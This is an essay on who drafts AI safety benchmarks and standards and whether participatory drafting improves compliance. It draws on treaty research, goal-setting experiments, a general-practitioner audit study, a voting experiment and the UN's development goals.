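# Expert and participatory drafting of AI safety benchmarks and standards

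## What are the ways of drafting a standard, and what counts as meeting it?

AI safety benchmarks and standards are tests and documents that developers, regulators and customers use to judge whether an artificial intelligence system is acceptably safe. The drafters may be a handful of specialists, a committee of company and government representatives, the company whose own product is in question, or a group that includes members of the public. Whether the choice of drafters makes much difference is an empirical question, and it is harder than it looks because drafting can succeed in one way and fail in another. Drafters can promptly finish a text that everyone ignores, or write one that everyone follows but that changes nothing.

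### Benchmarks, suites, standards and frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. For example, a researcher might collect 500 requests for help with serious crimes, give each one to a model, and record the share it refuses. The requests and the rule for counting refusals make up the benchmark, and the share is the score. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks and other tests used together to judge a model. A suite might combine the crime requests with a biology exam and a week in which hired specialists try to trick the model into helping with a crime.

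A standard is a document that states requirements or methods for many organisations to follow. Some are very exact. The American federal standard for child car seats is more than 18,000 words long, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) noted in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* that it specifies the temperature for washing the crash dummies' clothes. Standards for AI can be much looser. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not how well any particular model behaves.

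A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if those risks reach stated levels. For example, a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) might promise to test whether each new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and to add protections before releasing any model that can.

Standards are usually voluntary officially, but the law can give them legal effect. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay urging people who worry about advanced AI to help set standards, describe how this often happens in the United States. Industry specialists converge on good practice, a private standards body turns some of it into a standard, and the government then refers to that standard in its regulations. The European Union has a more formal process. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European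 Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with EU law. The committee now writing standards for the EU's AI Act follows this process.

### Who writes, who can block, who only comments

In expert drafting, a small group chosen for its knowledge writes the text and decides what goes in. The simplest case is a university team that writes test questions, sets the scoring rule and posts both online. Outsiders cannot block the text and can respond only once it is finished, by criticising it or declining to use it.

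Expert drafting with consultation adds a comment period, in which outsiders comment on a draft but the drafters decide what to change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held several rounds of open calls for comment while writing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. Consultation can be slow. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops about standards in other industries, where speakers said a new rule from the US workplace-safety agency can take up to 10 or 12 years, even though the agency controls the drafting throughout.

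In consensus drafting, a committee of stakeholders writes the standard, and the text advances only by general agreement or a vote. The best-known organizations that work this way are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve a new project, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must supply experts to work on it. The experts write a first draft as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. National bodies then get at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair decides when there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any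 important part of the interests concerned. The leadership must hear sustained opponents and try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but if that fails it can record the objection and proceed, so no single objector has a veto.

Members gain the power to block a draft at the formal votes. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical reasons. When only participating members vote, the second condition is stricter. With twenty votes, for example, 14 to 6 fails despite 70% approval, while 15 to 5 passes, so six countries can block the draft. A company or charity can block it only by persuading national bodies to vote its way. ISO asks its national members to show the draft to as wide a range of people at home as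 possible, and those people's comments inform the national vote. The procedure is therefore consensus drafting for those inside the committee but close to consultation for everyone else.

It is unclear how many people can really take part in drafting. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to membership fees, drafts that the public usually cannot see, finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds to read, and a pool of technical experts who mostly already work in industry. Its larger worry is that AI standards can involve moral questions, on which industry experts have no special standing. A committee of engineers can settle how to test a booster seat, but whether a set of training data is "representative" may be a mathematical, legal and moral question all at once. O'Keefe and colleagues share some of these worries and list industry capture and slowness among the drawbacks, but they also see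 an advantage in the multi-stakeholder process, because a text that survives it comes with evidence that it is politically viable.

In self-drafting, an organisation writes the commitment that will bind it, as AI companies do with their safety frameworks. Only the company can block the text, and it decides whether to listen to comments from others. It can also rewrite the text later.

In public deliberation, organisers recruit ordinary people, often by lottery, give them evidence and time to argue, and ask them what the text should contain. The public shares in the drafting if the organisers have committed to putting the group's conclusions into the text, but if experts may discard those conclusions, the exercise is a consultation with unusually well-informed commenters.

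Participatory drafting covers any procedure that gives people outside the expert group, such as those the text will bind or affect, a real say in its content. It includes stronger forms of public deliberation and, to a degree, the consensus committee. It helps to distinguish participants the text binds from those it affects, because they have quite different reasons to care how much it demands. A developer with a seat on the committee that will set its testing duties belongs to the first group, and a hospital patient whose scan an AI system reads belongs to the second.

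### Five outcomes, and some arithmetic

The most basic outcome is whether the drafters finish on time. ISO/IEC automatically cancel any project that has not reached its final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, which suggests that unfinished standards are a familiar problem. Adoption is the share of intended users who agree to follow the standard. Conformance is the share of its requirements that adopters carry out. Checking conformance is called conformity assessment, and it covers testing, inspection, auditing and certification. Stringency is how much the standard requires beyond what its users would have done anyway. Effectiveness is whether meeting its requirements makes anyone safer. A standard could be stringent but ineffective if, for example, it required developers to produce lengthy paperwork that nobody reads.

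An invented example shows how these factors interact. Standard A would cut some risk by 40 units if every developer carried out every requirement. It is demanding, so only 80% of developers adopt it, and those who do carry out only half of it. Standard B would cut the risk by at most 15 units, but it is easy to comply with, so 95% adopt it and they carry out 90% of it. Multiplying the potential reduction by adoption and conformance gives a reduction of 16 units for A and about 12.8 for B. A standard that arrives late reduces risk only for the rest of the period.

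| Case | Potential reduction | Adoption | Conformance | Years in force, out of five | Reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on time | 40 | 80% | 50% | 5 | 16.0 |
| B, on time | 15 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 12.8 |
| B, two years late | 15 | 95% | 90% | 3 | 7.7 |
| A, on time, weaker adoption | 40 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 10.0 |

A removes more risk than B, although B is more successful by the usual measure. Across all developers, whether or not they have adopted the standard, the industry carries out about 86% of what B requires and 40% of what A requires. If B's drafters needed two extra years to win that much agreement, B achieves less than half as much as A.

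The demanding standard is not always the right choice. If half of developers refuse A, it yields 10 and an on-time B beats it, though a delay of about thirteen months would erase B's lead. With the other numbers fixed, the two tie when A's adoption falls to about 64%. Small changes in the inputs reverse the ranking, so an argument for one drafting procedure over another needs evidence about several of these quantities.

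The arithmetic also rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that meeting half the requirements gives half the safety, which is wrong wherever one omission undermines the rest, as when a laboratory locks its doors but leaves a window open. The second is that all developers are alike. A few companies may account for most of the danger from frontier AI, and if the 20% who decline A include the most reckless of them, 16 is far too high for A.

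Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, partly because no public dataset records who adopts which standard. The interviewees said adoption of international AI standards was generally low, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. One reason they gave was that industry groups and government institutes publish competing guidance that serves much the same purpose.

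For a benchmark, adoption means that developers run the test and publish the result, and the nearest thing to conformance is the score. But the score is only indirect evidence of safety. A model could refuse all 500 crime requests because it refuses anything containing the word "poison", including a parent's question about a child who has swallowed cleaning fluid. Or it could refuse them because its developer trained it on those very items, and then help with a crime request that isn't on the list. In both cases the model would get a perfect score without being safe. The test would have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A more basic requirement is inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different people give the same item the same label, because someone has to decide whether each reply counts as a refusal. If two graders often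 disagree, the score depends partly on who did the grading. Even if they agreed perfectly, refusals on this list might not predict how the model responds to other requests.

### Why a high compliance rate can mean little

If developers already did two-thirds of what Standard B requires before it was written, B adds at most 5 units, and its yield on time is 4.3. The adoption and conformance figures do not change.

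Political scientists debated this in the 1990s in relation to treaties. One school had observed that states mostly keep the agreements they sign, and that those that don't are rarely punished. Its members concluded that enforcement matters less than people had thought, and that breaches come mainly from vague wording, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but disputed this conclusion, because states choose which treaties to write. If they mostly write treaties that require little change from what they would have done anyway, compliance will be high and punishment rare, but we can't infer from this how a demanding treaty would fare.

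In their analogy, a school board member wants to show that orchestra rehearsals waste money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes and finds few in either district. But she has not checked the programmes, and orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier pieces.

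Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Stringency is the same idea applied to standards. In their simple model of two countries that agree to lower tariffs, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying as the agreed cut grows, so deeper treaties need the threat of heavier punishment. In their numerical illustration, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37%.

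Their historical cases mostly fit. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at its existing level, and the second allowed total warheads to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was in force. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which they rank as the most ambitious arms agreement, also had the most violations. The case most relevant to drafting is a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then rose.

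The three chose these cases as counterexamples and say they are not typical. They also concede an exception in the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts with little enforcement, although they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet Union was responsible for much of this. Their point is about what can be inferred from compliance, and they don't object to shallow treaties as such. The point applies fairly well to AI, since a finding that nine in ten developers comply can't be interpreted without knowing what all ten were doing before. They suggest two rough baselines, practice at signing and the trend leading up to it. These could give very different answers in a field where practice changes every few months.

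Downs and colleagues also ask whether agreements with many members tend to be shallow, so that governments must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and including everyone. They answer, "We do not know." A consensus committee may also produce a shallow standard, since the easiest way to remove an objection is often to remove the requirement that provoked it. But having many members is different from having many drafters, and people who helped write a demanding text might conceivably work harder to meet it.

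### Comparing procedures that nobody chose at random

Even a good measure of stringency would not show what causes compliance. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) asks whether states comply with a treaty because they signed it, or whether the states that sign would have complied anyway. Von Stein compares the second possibility to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, the difference in health between them and the healthy patients doesn't show the drug's effect.

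Her test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, in which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and similar dealings abroad. Signatories restrict payments less, but von Stein found that among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. The Fund had been encouraging countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. She concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain countries.

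In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and, because they have staked their reputation, make them try harder than others when times get difficult. Some of the early clean-up may itself be an effect of the treaty, if countries were getting ready to join. Simmons's earlier study had put the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points, and von Stein's method brought it down to 13. Simmons and Hopkins traced most of that gap to modelling choices other than the correction for selection, above all how each side handled the passage of time. With those choices held fixed, the correction lowered the estimate only from 13.7 points to 9.8 in the first year after a country's last restriction. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got something close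 to the original figure. Selection seems to have been real, but it does not seem to explain the whole effect. It is sobering that competent people with three decades of yearly data on up to 133 countries could halve an estimate by changing the model, since nobody has comparable data for AI standards.

The choice of drafting procedure introduces a second selection effect, because officials and companies choose procedures to suit the subject and the politics. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that traditional consensus bodies handle well-established "trailing-edge" questions and that newer, more agile institutions handle the fast-moving technical ones. If policymakers follow that advice, consensus committees will get the settled subjects. A researcher who later compares the two groups of standards may well find that the consensus standards are more widely adopted and need fewer revisions, even if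 the procedure contributed nothing to either result.

The bias can also make participation look worse than it is. A government may open the drafting to everyone because it expects a fight, and critics will then blame the participation for the delay. Comparing two procedures on the same subject at the same time would help, but such pairs are rare. Random assignment would help more. It is hard to imagine randomly assigning companies or countries to drafting procedures, but psychologists can randomly assign individuals either to help set a goal or to receive one. That removes the selection problem, but the goals in such experiments are much smaller in scope than an AI safety standard.

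## Do people try harder to meet goals they helped to set?

The case for participatory drafting often rests on the idea that people work harder towards a goal they helped to set. Psychologists have tested this since the 1940s. The answer depends a good deal on what else participation changes. Participants may also learn how to reach the goal, or may choose an easier or harder one than their boss would have.

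### A pyjama factory in Virginia

In the 1940s the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation, a pyjama maker in Marion, Virginia, often had to change how its employees did their jobs, and many of them slowed down or quit when it did. Coch and French (1948), in *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, tested different ways of introducing a change on four groups totalling 46 workers.

Following the factory's normal routine, managers told the 18 pressers that competition made a new method necessary, explained the new piece rate (the pay for each unit of work) and answered questions. At a meeting with the 13 folders, managers showed them two garments that looked the same, although one had sold for twice the price of the other, and asked for help cutting costs. The folders then chose a few people from their group to work out the new method and do the timed trials that would set the new rate. Two groups of inspectors,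 with eight and seven members, were small enough for everyone to take part in this work.

The pressers quarrelled with their supervisor, and 17% of them (three people) quit within 40 days. According to a popular retelling, Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019), their output fell to about two-thirds of its old level and stayed there for a month. Nobody in the other groups quit. The folders recovered within about two weeks, and the inspectors ended up about 14% above their previous output. About ten weeks later, the factory moved the remaining pressers to another new job, this time with full participation, and they recovered quickly too. This is evidence against the idea that the pressers were simply difficult people. Coch and French concluded that resistance comes from the context of a change and not from the individual (Burnes, *Understanding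 Resistance to Change*, 2015).

The experiment is weak evidence about participation, though. The groups were tiny, they did different jobs, and nobody assigned workers to them at random. Participation also came with other differences. The folders and inspectors heard a more vivid argument for the change, helped to design the method, and supplied the timings used to set their own pay rate, so they may have had a better method or an easier target. French and two colleagues later ran a similar experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory and found no difference in output.

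### Latham and Erez disagree

Later researchers tried to separate the combined factors. By the 1970s psychologists had good evidence that people given a specific, difficult goal outperform people told to do their best. This complicates studies of participation, because if people who set their own goals choose harder ones, they may do better for that reason alone.

Latham, Steele and Saari, in *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, controlled for goal difficulty when testing whether participation affects performance. They let some people help set their goals and assigned others goals of equal difficulty. Another group received goals drawn at random from the hardest quarter of those that participants had set. This group outperformed people who had helped to set easier goals. When the goals were equally difficult, participation made no difference, regardless of personality.

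In a related experiment, college students assembled toys. Some helped decide how to do the task and others did not. In each group, some helped set their goals, some were given goals, and some were told only to do their best. *The Motivational Effects of Participation Versus Goal Setting on Performance* reports that students who participated felt they had more influence, but performed better only to the extent that they set difficult goals. Students in every condition understood the task well and accepted their goals, so participation could do little to improve either.

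Miriam Erez, an Israeli psychologist, had contrary evidence. In her studies, people who had discussed a goal as a group accepted it more readily, and their acceptance and commitment predicted how well they did. She and Gary Latham, who had led the work on matched goals, agreed to resolve the disagreement by designing experiments together, with Edwin Locke, a leading researcher on goal setting, as mediator. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how the two began by systematically reviewing each other's studies.

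Latham, Erez and Locke ran four experiments, published in 1988, and found that Latham's and Erez's results had conflicted mainly because their studies assigned goals differently. When Latham assigned a goal, he was friendly, explained why he was asking for it and expressed confidence that the person could reach it. In Erez's studies, the experimenter only stated the goal, in a sentence or so. People who were told the goal without reasons did worse than people who had helped to set it, while those given the same goal with reasons did about as well as the people who had helped. Other differences between the two laboratories mattered less, such as whether people had set themselves a personal goal before they received the assigned one.

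Erez and Latham had both been right about their own experiments, since Erez had compared participation with a curt instruction and Latham had compared it with a well-explained request. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a standard, because giving reasons takes much less effort than giving everyone a seat on the committee. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study and had little to lose by going along with the experimenter, so a company that dislikes a costly requirement may find the reasons for it less persuasive than they did.

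### What the wider literature adds

Reviews that pool many studies have mostly found small benefits from participation. Wagner (1994), in *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction*, concluded that participation at work tends to improve performance and satisfaction, but by so little that it may not matter in practice.

These averages come largely from individuals, but a standard usually needs groups of people to act together. *Goal setting in teams* points out that motivation may work differently in a team, where members depend on one another. In a meta-analysis called *The Effect of Goal Setting on Group Performance*, Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011) found that groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with vague ones by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. The researchers had expected the benefit to depend on whether the group took part in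 setting its goal, but participation made no noticeable difference.

Participation seems to improve performance more when people use it to work out a method than when they use it to set the goal. Latham, Winters and Locke (1994) gave people a more complicated task than assembling toys, and separately varied whether people helped to set the goal and whether they worked out a strategy with others. Helping to set the goal made no difference. Those who had discussed strategy performed better, apparently because they found better strategies and became more confident that they could do the task.

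### Doctors who wrote their own standards

A study of family doctors in the north of England more closely resembled the drafting of a real standard. Between 1982 and 1990, researchers recruited experienced general practitioners who trained new ones, and 84 completed the study. They worked in ten small groups, and each group wrote a clinical standard for one childhood condition, setting out what a good doctor should do at each step. Two groups wrote standards for each of the five conditions: acute cough, acute vomiting, itchy rash, bedwetting and recurrent wheezy chest.

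*Application of a Latin square experimental design in health services research* (Steen, 1997) describes how the researchers then set up the comparison. For a second condition, each group received a standard that another group had written. For a third, it received figures comparing its practice with everyone else's, for a fourth only its own figures, and for a fifth nothing. The researchers assigned the groups at random so that two groups received each treatment for each condition.

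This design has a big advantage over comparing doctors who write standards with doctors who don't. Every doctor wrote a standard, so unusually keen doctors appear on both sides of the comparison. If the doctors who wrote the cough standard changed how they treated coughs but not bedwetting, general enthusiasm is a poor explanation.

*Medical audit in general practice. I* (1992), the official account of the results in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that doctors changed their prescribing in the directions the standards recommended, in a sample of 3,500 children. Each change was either limited to the doctors who had written the standard for that condition or significantly larger among them. Steen, a statistician who joined the project near its end, gives detailed figures for antibiotics. An odds ratio below 1 means that writing the standard made a prescription less likely.

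| Condition | Advice on antibiotics | Prescribed by the standard's writers, afterwards | Prescribed in all other consultations | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cough | Avoid indiscriminate use | 27.2% | 41.9% | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Recurrent wheezy chest | Avoid indiscriminate use | 23.3% | 35.5% | 0.61 (0.35–1.05) |
| Itchy rash | Use for infected eczema and impetigo | 16.9% | 6.5% | 3.41 (1.69–6.87) |
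| Acute vomiting | Nothing unequivocal | 28.9% | 22.7% | 1.22 (0.67–2.21) |
| Bedwetting | Nothing unequivocal | 11.1% | 9.8% | 1.23 (0.38–3.93) |

Doctors prescribed less where the standards they had written recommended restraint and more where the standards recommended treatment. Their prescribing didn't clearly change where the standards gave no clear advice. This pattern is hard to explain unless the doctors were following the standards.

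The rest of the evidence is weaker than the journal's summary suggests. The *BMJ* paper lists increases in prescribing of several other drugs, including rehydration fluids for vomiting. When Steen tested the non-antibiotic treatments condition by condition, the only clear change was for bedwetting, where the standards advised against tricyclic antidepressants except as a last resort. After writing the standard, doctors prescribed drugs of this kind in 6 of 36 consultations, compared with 40 of 108 for other doctors in the same period. The project team had argued for a more sensitive test that assumed the directions of change in advance, but Steen found that this explained the data no better than assuming a change for bedwetting alone. The *BMJ* paper also says that doctors "discharged" fewer children, but Steen found that this was no longer significant once he allowed for a general change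 over time.

He found few effects overall, though children with recurrent wheezy chest seemed to recover better if their doctor had written the standard for it. He warned that the study had little power to detect effects, because many doctors lost enthusiasm for the paperwork and the samples shrank.

The study is a poor test of whether writing a standard affects doctors more than receiving one, because the comparison column in the table combines recipients, doctors who got feedback or nothing, and everyone's consultations from before the standards existed. Steen tested separately whether receiving a standard or either kind of feedback had affected antibiotic prescribing, and the result did not meet the threshold he had set (p = 0.06, against a required 0.01). Receiving a standard may still have had a modest effect.

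Besides having a say in the standard, the writers met repeatedly, studied the condition and argued about treatment, while the recipients only got a document. Steen notes that most of the project's resources went into the drafting. He suggests that a better trial would have sent every doctor a finished standard for the conditions they had not written about, since drafting should be compared with that less expensive alternative. The writers probably didn't do better merely because they gave themselves an easier standard to meet, since the standards that different groups wrote for a condition gave similar advice on antibiotics.

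Half of the groups also exchanged drafts with a panel that included two consultant paediatricians. Steen detected no effect of this exchange on prescribing, perhaps because the groups without specialist help had reached much the same recommendations.

### A rule people vote for and the same rule imposed

In all of these studies, people take part through discussion, which also teaches them things. Economists have isolated a simpler kind of participation, in which people only vote on a rule that somebody else has written. Earlier laboratory experiments had found that punishments and rewards raised contributions to a common fund more when the players had chosen them democratically. But groups that vote for a punishment may contain more people who want to cooperate anyway, which is the same selection problem that makes treaties hard to evaluate. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions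 and Behavior*, found a way to avoid this problem.

Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. For example, each might earn 50 if both cooperate and 40 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 60 and leaves the other with 10. The proposed rule fines anyone who defects against a cooperator. A fine of 12 would cut that player's earnings to 48, less than the 50 from cooperating. Under the rule, players do better to cooperate if they expect their partner to, and to defect if they don't.

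The experiment then proceeded as follows.

1. Everyone voted on whether to adopt the rule, so the researchers knew who supported it.
2. A computer decided at random, for each group, whether the votes would count.
3. If they counted, the majority decided. If they didn't, the computer imposed the rule or withheld it at random.
4. The players learned whether the rule was in force and whether the vote or the computer had decided, and then played again.

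The computer ignored some votes at random, so the groups on which it imposed the rule contained an ordinary mix of supporters and opponents. The researchers could then compare supporters in groups that had voted for the rule with supporters in groups where the computer had imposed it, and do the same for opponents.

For example, suppose half of all players support the rule, but supporters make up three-quarters of the players in groups that adopt it by vote.

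| Case | Supporters who cooperate | Opponents who cooperate | Share of supporters | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule imposed | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Rule chosen by vote | 90% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Rule chosen by vote, reweighted to the normal mix | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The effect of voting itself is 10 points. A naive comparison would give 20, because it would also include the 10 points that come from the larger share of supporters in groups that adopted the rule. The reweighting assumes that supporters in those groups resemble supporters elsewhere. That could fail if, for instance, a friendly first round made a whole group more likely both to vote for the rule and to cooperate later.

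Dal Bó and colleagues found that the rule raised cooperation more when the players had chosen it. They had already reported in a 2007 version that the difference remained after they controlled for selection. A follow-up, *The Democracy Effect*, applied the reweighting method to the 2010 data and confirmed the effect. It also reported a second experiment, in which people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. The method showed no effect of voting in that experiment.

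The contrast suggests that the vote may have worked partly by changing what players expected of each other. A player who learns that the rule passed can infer that many others wanted it, which in this game is a reason to cooperate. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* separates this signal from a "democracy premium", meaning any effect on behaviour that remains after accounting for both selection and signals. Comparing supporters with supporters removes selection but not the signal. It is hard to say how much of the effect comes from a sense of obligation to a rule one voted on. The null result in the second experiment gives some reason to think that this part is small, but the two experiments differed in other ways that could also explain the result.

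### Three ways participation could work

People who help set a goal may be more committed to it and try harder because they regard it as theirs. Taking part may also teach them how to reach the goal, or let them change how difficult it is.

The evidence for difficulty is the most direct. Latham and colleagues eliminated the advantage of participation by assigning equally difficult goals, and reversed it by assigning harder ones. Information has good support on complicated tasks, both from the 1994 strategy experiment and probably from the doctors, who spent months learning about the conditions they wrote standards for. On simple tasks there is little to learn, so the benefit is small. Commitment is the most intuitive explanation but has the weakest support. Erez's results show that it can matter when the alternative is an order without explanation, but a few sentences of explanation helped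 nearly as much as participation. The factory experiment fits all three mechanisms, so it can't help us choose between them.

If participation works by giving people information, the drafters of a standard could get much of the benefit from training and worked examples after the text is finished. If it works by making people more committed, those bound by the standard need a say before the text is finished. If it works by changing how difficult the goals are, the effect depends on whether participants will push for a stricter or looser standard.

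That last point makes it risky to apply these findings to companies. Students gain little from choosing an easy goal for assembling toys, but a company that helps to write its own testing duties can save money for years by weakening them. The invented Standard A from earlier cut risk by 16 units. Suppose that participation raises conformance from 50% to 55%, but the participants bargain the potential reduction down from 40 units to 35. With adoption still at 80%, the standard now cuts risk by 15.4 units, because the fairly small loss of stringency outweighs the modest gain in effort.

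The people who negotiate a standard for a company are also rarely the ones who carry it out, whereas the doctors in the north of England treated the children themselves. A large AI developer might send two policy specialists to a drafting committee, while the engineers who will run the tests first see the text when it is published. Those engineers are in the position of the doctors who received another group's standard, and whatever the specialists learned or came to care about may not reach them.

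The voting experiment may apply better to AI developers, since it concerns what people do when their best choice depends on what everyone else does. Developers could be in a similar position if each would pay for slow, careful testing as long as its rivals did the same. A public vote might then reassure each developer that the others meant to comply. But in the laboratory, the fine was automatic and the rule bound everyone in the group. A developer that loses the vote on a voluntary standard can decline to adopt it, and none of these experiments measured how often that would happen.

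## Did broad consultation make the UN's development goals more likely to be met?

The United Nations has twice set goals for whole countries. A small group of officials and experts wrote the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which ran until 2015 and dealt mainly with poverty, disease and schooling in poorer countries. Governments negotiated their successors, the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), in open meetings, while the UN asked millions of people what they wanted. Progress against child deaths sped up in the MDG years, whereas the world is badly behind on the SDGs. This doesn't show that experts write better goals, because the two sets differ in so many other ways.

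### Eight goals from a few officials

World leaders adopted a broad Millennium Declaration at a summit in 2000, but the goals appeared a year later, in a report by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. Officials took goals and targets from the Declaration, and experts added indicators, the statistics for measuring progress. The list had eight goals and, at first, 18 targets and 48 indicators. David Malone, writing for the United Nations University in 2015, describes a secretive process with "very few pens", although the drafters consulted people outside the UN. In Rural 21's *SDGs* (2015), the development economist Stephan Klasen traces the list further back, to a committee of aid donors at the OECD.

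According to Fukuda-Parr (2022) in *Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and the Promise of a Transformative Agenda*, the drafters set the targets by extrapolating from past trends. Most targets also measured progress from 1990, so ten of the 25 years had passed before the goals existed. Downs and colleagues would have called the targets shallow, at least for the world as a whole, but they demanded much more of countries that had made little progress in the 1990s.

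The secrecy annoyed governments. Some, including the United States, complained that Annan had exceeded his authority. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, took four years to endorse the goals formally. Malone says little happened until 2005, when the G8 group of large economies announced $40 billion in debt relief for poorer countries.

### How the list grew to 169 targets

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) began at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, after a Colombian official, Paula Caballero, spent a year promoting the idea. Governments at the conference called for a drafting process open to all interested groups and a short list of goals that would be easy to communicate.

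Several bodies then wrote lists of goals. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a group of scientists and other specialists, produced one. A High-Level Panel of 27 politicians, executives and campaigners, chaired by the leaders of Indonesia, Liberia and the United Kingdom, produced another. Governments eventually adopted the list from the General Assembly's Open Working Group.

| Drafters | Published | Goals | Targets | Targets per goal |
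|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN officials and experts (MDGs) | 2001 | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| High-Level Panel | May 2013 | 12 | about 55 | 4.6 |
| SDSN | June 2013 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Open Working Group (SDGs) | July 2014 | 17 | 169 | 9.9 |

*The Post-2015 Sustainable Development Goals* (Hearn and Strew, 2015) explains that 70 countries shared the Working Group's 30 seats. This was meant to break up the regional blocs that usually negotiate at the UN, and diplomats who took part told Fukuda-Parr that smaller countries had more influence as a result. The group first discussed each theme, with talks by invited experts, and then began drafting. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Hungary and Kenya, wrote the drafts, a job that UN staff would normally have done. They also met campaigners and business groups every morning. The group reached agreement after about 16 months, and all 193 member states adopted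 the goals in September 2015, on schedule.

The UN consulted the public while governments drafted the SDGs by consensus. According to Esser (2017), in *The Sustainable Development Goals*, it held national consultations in 88 countries and online discussions of eleven themes. More than seven million people answered a survey that asked them to pick six priorities out of 16. Unlike the governments, the people consulted could not block anything.

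The consultation does not seem to have caused the length of the list of goals. Spijkers and Honniball (2015), in *Developing Global Public Participation (2)*, report that the High-Level Panel heard from more than 5,000 civil society organisations and 250 chief executives and still produced only 12 goals. The panel was free to leave suggestions out. They complain that it never explained what influence any of the contributions had.

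In the Working Group, each government could hold out for its own targets. A hypothetical example shows why such a list grows. Suppose the world has 100 units of attention to divide equally among 18 targets, so that each gets 5.6. A country that adds a nineteenth gains 5.3 units for its favourite cause, while every other target loses only 0.3. Countries therefore have a reason to propose targets and little reason to oppose each other's. With 169 targets, each gets 0.6 units. Removing one would give each of the others less than 0.004, so hardly any country will push to remove it, and its sponsor will defend it.

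*Lost in Transformation?* (2016), an essay on the politics of the SDGs, calls the negotiations a "progressive" deadlock. Western governments wanted the inequality goal to cover discrimination within countries, while developing countries wanted it to cover fairer trade rules and more say in international financial institutions, so the negotiators included both. By mid-2014 almost every government was complaining about the number of targets, but none would give up its own. Klasen adds that once drafters have accepted many requests from others, they have no good grounds for refusing the next one.

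The open process then protected the text from editing. The main group of developing countries argued that the UN should leave the list as it was because the Working Group had agreed on it openly. Malone reports that even ambassadors instructed to reopen the deal were reluctant to do so because reaching it had been so exhausting.

The list was also long for other reasons. The Panel had left out inequality, sustainable consumption and several environmental subjects, so the Working Group had more to cover. But at the Panel's rate of 4.6 targets per goal, 17 goals would have had only about 78 targets. Some of the remaining targets are promises of finance and technology, which developing countries had wanted for decades.

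Frustration with the MDGs also contributed. *Lost in Transformation?* points out that international goals for water have alternated between short and long lists since the 1980s, as each generation of drafters reacted against the last. When its author suggested in 2009 that the next set should have ten goals, an architect of the MDGs called that too many.

### What happened to each set

The best evidence on the MDGs comes from McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*. They worked out how fast each developing country had been improving before the goals, projected that trend to 2015, and measured the gap between the projection and what happened. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 children in a country die before age five, and the rate has been falling by 2% a year. After 15 years it would be about 74. If the decline sped up to 4% a year, the rate would be about 54, which means 20 fewer deaths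 for every 1,000 births in the final year.

Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* summarises McArthur and Rasmussen's updated figures. Faster progress saved between 20.9 and 30.3 million lives, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Children account for 9.7 to 18.7 million of the lives saved. The range is wide because the estimates depend on the baseline. Progress was unusually slow in the early 1990s, so a baseline covering the whole decade gives higher estimates of the gains in the MDG years than one covering 1996 to 2001. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than the old trend implied.

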